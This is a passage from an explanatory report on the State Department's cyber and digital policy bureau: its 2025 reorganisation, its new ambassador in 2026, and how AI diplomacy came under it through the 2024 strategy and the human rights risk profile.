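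Foreign aid is an example of what they were worried about. The office that helped other countries build their cyber defences went to Emerging Threats, while the team that managed the money stayed in CDP. The bureau had developed a way to send experts to a country under attack in as little as two days, according to CyberScoop's commentary. One person told Cybersecurity Dive it was unclear whether this programme would remain effective with its support staff scattered. If Costa Rica asked for help today, one under secretary would probably handle the response to the attack and another the aid money and advice on 5G. There might also be less money, since the administration had dissolved USAID, CDP's partner in much of this work, and frozen foreign aid earlier in 2025.

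In its notification, the department blamed "unclear, overlapping, or duplicative mandates" among its offices for slowing its response to crises. A spokesperson said the reorganisation would make the department "more accountable, more accessible, and more transparent". State argued that CDP belonged with the officials responsible for trade and business because it promoted American technology and standards, and claimed that the move would "elevate" the bureau's central functions.

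This argument is partly reasonable. Digital Freedom overlapped with DRL, and Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in S/TECH, told FedScoop she could see the logic of a reorganisation because there were redundancies in science and technology. She objected to the dismissals, which removed people needed to carry out the administration's own technology policy. The argument is much weaker for the security unit. State identified no other office that duplicated the unit's work, and moving its three offices intact to a new bureau removed no duplication. The move also made accountability harder, because two under secretaries now shared responsibility for cyber diplomacy.

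The critics were making predictions, though State's own staff had made much the same ones in 2018. Within weeks of the dismissals, a person familiar with the bureau told Cybersecurity Dive that its work had "ground to a halt", but that doesn't show what happened later. The department addressed the risk of turf wars only by promising that CDP would "better coordinate" with the offices that took over its work.

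### New leadership in 2026

Bachus's departure left CDP without a leader, and Russ Headlee later ran it on an interim basis. The ambassador's post stayed empty for about a year and a half after Fick left. Matishak (2026) reports in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady on 7 August 2026, making him the second person to hold the post. The 51 to 47 vote covered a package of more than 70 nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him.

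Cassady came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications policy, and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission. That experience suits the work on networks and technical standards that CDP kept. Senators challenged him little at his hearing in April 2026, where he spoke of working with "trusted partners" on secure and open digital systems. When asked whether the United States should send advanced computer chips to China, he said he did not yet have a strong view.

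Matishak was unsure how much influence Cassady would have in a smaller bureau. The founding statute made the ambassador responsible for coordinating with allies after a major cyberattack, but the diplomats who specialised in that work had moved to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Cassady would need another under secretary's cooperation to use them.

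## How artificial intelligence entered the bureau's portfolio

Cassady also took over, at least formally, much of the State Department's diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI). The role was fairly new for CDP. The department had launched the bureau in 2022 to handle cyberspace and digital technologies in general, and Congress did not include AI among the twenty duties it gave the bureau's head that December.

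### What the law allows

AI can still be the bureau's responsibility under a fairly natural reading of the U.S. Code. Congress put CDP's head in charge of the department's cyber diplomacy, which it defined to include data flows and "information and communications technology standards". Rules for testing an AI system or labelling its output are arguably such standards, and AI companies often need to move data across borders. The head must also promote good conditions abroad for technology investment, which could include investment in the data centres that run AI.

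These duties cover only parts of AI policy. An AI system that picks military targets, for example, raises questions that have little to do with data flows or investment. To give CDP the lead on AI in general, a Secretary would have to rely on the clauses that let him assign the bureau other issues, and he could use the same discretion to give that lead to someone else.

Nothing in the statute prevents CDP from working on AI, even if Congress left AI out on purpose. Blinken had already planned a separate envoy for emerging technology, and lawmakers may have expected the envoy to cover it. But the statute's open-ended clauses would make little sense if the bureau could handle only the subjects Congress had named.

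### The special envoy's office

The envoy's office, S/TECH, opened on 3 January 2023, eleven days after the founding statute became law. According to the U.S. State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), the department created the office because new technologies had become integral to foreign policy and the competition to develop them was intensifying. The department's web page *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* described the office's mission as furthering America's "competitive advantages" in these technologies, partly through cooperation with allies.

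S/TECH led on AI, while CDP covered cyber and digital policy more broadly. CDP officials told GAO that the two offices overlapped where AI policy involved internet governance. A typical case would be a rule on labelling AI-generated images, which concerns both the companies that build the AI and the websites that carry the images.

It is unclear which of the two offices was senior. In January 2024, GAO reported that S/TECH answered to the Deputy Secretary through CDP's ambassador-at-large, which would mean that Fick supervised the envoy and had some authority over AI diplomacy. In April 2025, however, GAO told Congress that S/TECH reported directly to the Secretary, which would mean that it had a shorter reporting line to the Secretary than CDP did.

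GAO did not explain why its two accounts of S/TECH's reporting line differ. State may have changed the reporting line between the two, or one account may be wrong. The organisation chart in GAO's 2024 report adds to the doubt by placing S/TECH beside CDP rather than beneath it. State's website listed S/TECH under the Secretary in March 2023, but this doesn't settle the question, because both GAO accounts place S/TECH within the Office of the Secretary, and an office there can answer to someone else day to day.

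The 2025 reorganisation was supposed to move S/TECH's functions to CDP. The American Institute of Physics had reported rumours that spring that State would consolidate S/TECH, which the founding statute did not protect. According to FedScoop, people did not expect the layoffs that followed at either office. CDP gained its clearest responsibility for AI just as the department dismissed S/TECH's civil servants.

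### Digital solidarity and the 2024 strategy

CDP had helped to shape AI policy before then. It led the work on the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, which the State Department published in May 2024. The strategy covered the next three to five years, and its central idea was "digital solidarity". Officials defined this as a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and provide mutual support. They credited the idea to Pablo Chavez, who had proposed it in a 2022 article.

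Adam Segal, who criticised the break-up of the bureau in 2025, was a senior adviser there when the strategy came out. In GovCIO Media & Research's *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy*, he said digital solidarity meant helping countries build their digital systems, aiding them when they suffered digital harm, and building their capacity. The aid to Costa Rica after the ransomware attacks fits all three.

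The rival to digital solidarity was digital sovereignty, under which a government might keep data at home, favour domestic suppliers or block foreign ones. State argued that such policies often undermined growth and security. They also hurt American technology companies, and in the same strategy the department opposed digital services taxes. Digital solidarity was an offer of help and also an argument for keeping foreign markets open to American firms.

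On AI, officials thought the change might come even faster than the spread of the internet had. They expected benefits for food security, health care and disaster preparation, and listed a wide range of risks:

- **Economic harm:** inequality, instability, weaker competition and disruption to jobs.
- **Harm to individuals:** discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to consumers.
- **Political harm:** disinformation, surveillance and repression.
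- **Security threats:** stronger cyberattacks, military uses without proper safeguards, and tampering with the data that AI systems learn from.

The department also worried that the energy demands of advanced chips and data centres could keep some countries from developing their own AI. It did not list an advanced AI system escaping human control among its concerns, although it called for investment in ways to "measure, evaluate, and verify" such systems.

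Much of the response consisted of voluntary agreements. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made commitments to President Biden on safe and transparent development, and eight more joined in September. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, built on these commitments in a process led by Japan and in October released a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should, for example, look for risks before and after release, report what their systems can and cannot do, and help users identify AI-generated content.

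The United States and 27 other countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The American and British AI safety institutes agreed to work together on measuring risk. Other discussions took place at the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the Council of Europe (a human rights body).

The White House, Japan and Britain had led most of these efforts. State's job was largely to persuade others to join, including countries and companies outside the G7 that had not accepted the code. The department was also seeking support for a political declaration covering all military uses of AI, not only autonomous weapons.

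Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave State the broader task of strengthening American leadership abroad. The department was working with USAID and the Commerce Department on a guide to using AI in developing countries. It planned to lead a group of federal agencies working on detecting and labelling synthetic content, and was working with Homeland Security to protect critical infrastructure from AI failures and attacks. In the strategy, officials assigned this work to the department as a whole. CDP helped write the document but may not have run every programme.

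The strategy ended with a list of early signs of progress. On AI, these included international consensus on guiding principles, investment in testing advanced systems, and global norms for responsible use. Officials set no deadlines or numerical targets for them, so almost any new agreement could count as progress.

That September, Deputy Secretary Richard Verma travelled to Lithuania to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The U.S. State Department (2024) described it as the first treaty to define a shared baseline for government uses of AI that respect human rights. The United States would still have to ratify the treaty to be bound by it.

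### The human rights profile

Biden's order had also directed State to develop guidance on the risks that AI poses to human rights. The department released it on 25 July 2024 as the U.S. State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). A profile of this kind applies a general method of managing risk to one subject. State used the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides the work into four functions:

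| Function | Purpose | Examples of what State recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | Publish a policy on AI and human rights; train staff to spot harmful bias; check outside suppliers |
| Map | Understand the setting and find risks | Consult people the system could affect; give it a limited purpose; consider alternatives that don't use AI |
| Measure | Assess and track risks | Choose indicators of harm; involve assessors who did not build the system |
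| Manage | Respond to problems | Deal first with the most likely and serious harms; report incidents publicly; offer a way to seek redress |

Suppose a welfare agency wants software that flags suspicious claims. If it followed the profile, it would first ask claimants and civil society groups what could go wrong, and check whether the software was better than a less risky alternative, such as more caseworkers. It would then test whether the software made more mistakes about some groups than others. After launch, it would need an office where people could challenge a wrongful denial of benefits, and a plan for retiring the software if it did unacceptable harm.

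State distinguished governments' obligations to protect human rights from companies' responsibility to respect them. Under its guidance, governments should also make sure that victims can go to court or seek another remedy, and companies should check for harm, act on what they find and track the results. The guidance was not binding, and State attached no penalty for ignoring it.

Before the guidance was released, Castro's *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* urged the department to emphasise the risk of inaction as well as the risks of using AI. The department partly did so by telling organisations to weigh benefits as well as harms, giving the example of AI that finds signs of forced labour. But it also recommended showing that an AI system was better than less risky alternatives, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to use AI.

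Wells (2024), in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, complained that the profile read as if the United States did not want to lead on AI and human rights. The complaint has some merit because the guidance is not enforced, but a foreign ministry has little power to regulate American companies. Senators Welch and Durbin (2024) were more positive, calling the guidance "a critical first step in protecting vulnerable populations" in *Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI*. Their letter was mainly about AI in armed conflict, where voluntary advice to companies is unlikely to be enough.

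CDP published the profile, but it is less clear who wrote it. The document has the bureau's name at the top, and the State Department filed it among CDP's releases. The text credits only the department, as does NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). According to the May 2024 strategy, State and USAID were developing the guidance with NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP)* is right that CDP released the profile, but the bureau may not be its only author.

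### The division of AI work since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, he ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to finished applications. The Commerce Department runs it in consultation with State. CDP is well suited to State's share of this work because it kept the unit for networks and data flows.

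In May 2026, Russ Headlee represented CDP at an AI ministerial between the United States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bureau was therefore still taking part in AI diplomacy ten months after the dismissals, though attending one meeting is little evidence of how much it could do with its smaller staff.

The Bureau of Emerging Threats, which opened in March 2026, handles the use of AI as a weapon. It deals with adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that use technology for espionage or military advantage, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). Department spokesperson Tommy Pigott said it would cover current and future threats, as Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats* (2026) reported.

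Particle News' *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, an automated summary, lists five offices covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. The disruptive technology office probably handles most AI work, though an AI-assisted cyberattack could involve several offices.

This division is clear enough when one country wants to buy American AI and another is using AI to spy, but it is harder to apply when a friendly government is considering buying a data centre from a Chinese company. CDP would have reason to promote an American alternative, while Emerging Threats would worry about espionage. Critics of the 2019 plan had raised much the same problem about 5G.

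Separately, the department released a plan in October 2025 to give diplomats AI tools, including a chatbot called StateChat, according to CDO Magazine's *US State Department Unveils 2026 AI Strategy with Two Core Goals* (2025). The department's data and technology officials, not CDP, have promoted these tools.

A former employee argues in Not So Foreign Policy's *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted* that State embraced AI while firing the people who understood it. The essay's claim that the department "dismantled" CDP is overstated, since the bureau still exists and has a new ambassador. The author also had a personal stake, having given up a CDP-sponsored technology diplomacy fellowship because of the expected cuts. The underlying point is still good, because using a chatbot does not prepare a diplomat to negotiate AI standards.

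### How the aims changed

The Biden administration set out its aims in a single strategy, while those of the Trump administration come from several shorter plans and statements. This makes the comparison uneven, but the main differences are clear:

| | 2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Harm to people and societies, as well as threats from hostile states | Adversaries' use of AI for espionage or military advantage |
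| Rights | Human rights as a basis for AI rules | No unit for online rights in CDP; a focus on free speech elsewhere in the department |
| Infrastructure | Secure networks and data centres from trusted suppliers | Exports of American technology and standards |
| Adoption | Help for poorer countries to use AI, with safeguards | Sales of American AI abroad; AI tools for diplomats |

In 2024, officials argued that countries had little time to agree on common principles for AI, and that adversaries would fill the gap if the United States did not lead. They also thought that safeguards at home would make American diplomacy more credible. Rubio puts more weight on winning the AI race. He called victory "nonnegotiable" and said America had to remain dominant to promote prosperity and protect its security, according to ExecutiveGov.

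The change in infrastructure policy is partly about whose products the United States promotes. Brian Street, a former CDP official, told Not So Foreign Policy that the alternatives to Chinese equipment CDP supported were usually not exclusively American. The bureau would back the European companies Nokia and Ericsson if that kept Chinese suppliers out. A programme to export American AI leaves less room for supporting foreign companies.

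State's approach to AI has also changed less than its slogans have. S/TECH's mission was about competitive advantage from the start, and in 2024 State already wanted to protect innovation from "regulatory excesses" and compete with Chinese suppliers. The biggest change concerns rights. With the 2024 profile, State wanted American companies and friendly governments, as well as rivals, to check their own AI systems for harm. When State launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats, the AI risks it described came from adversaries.
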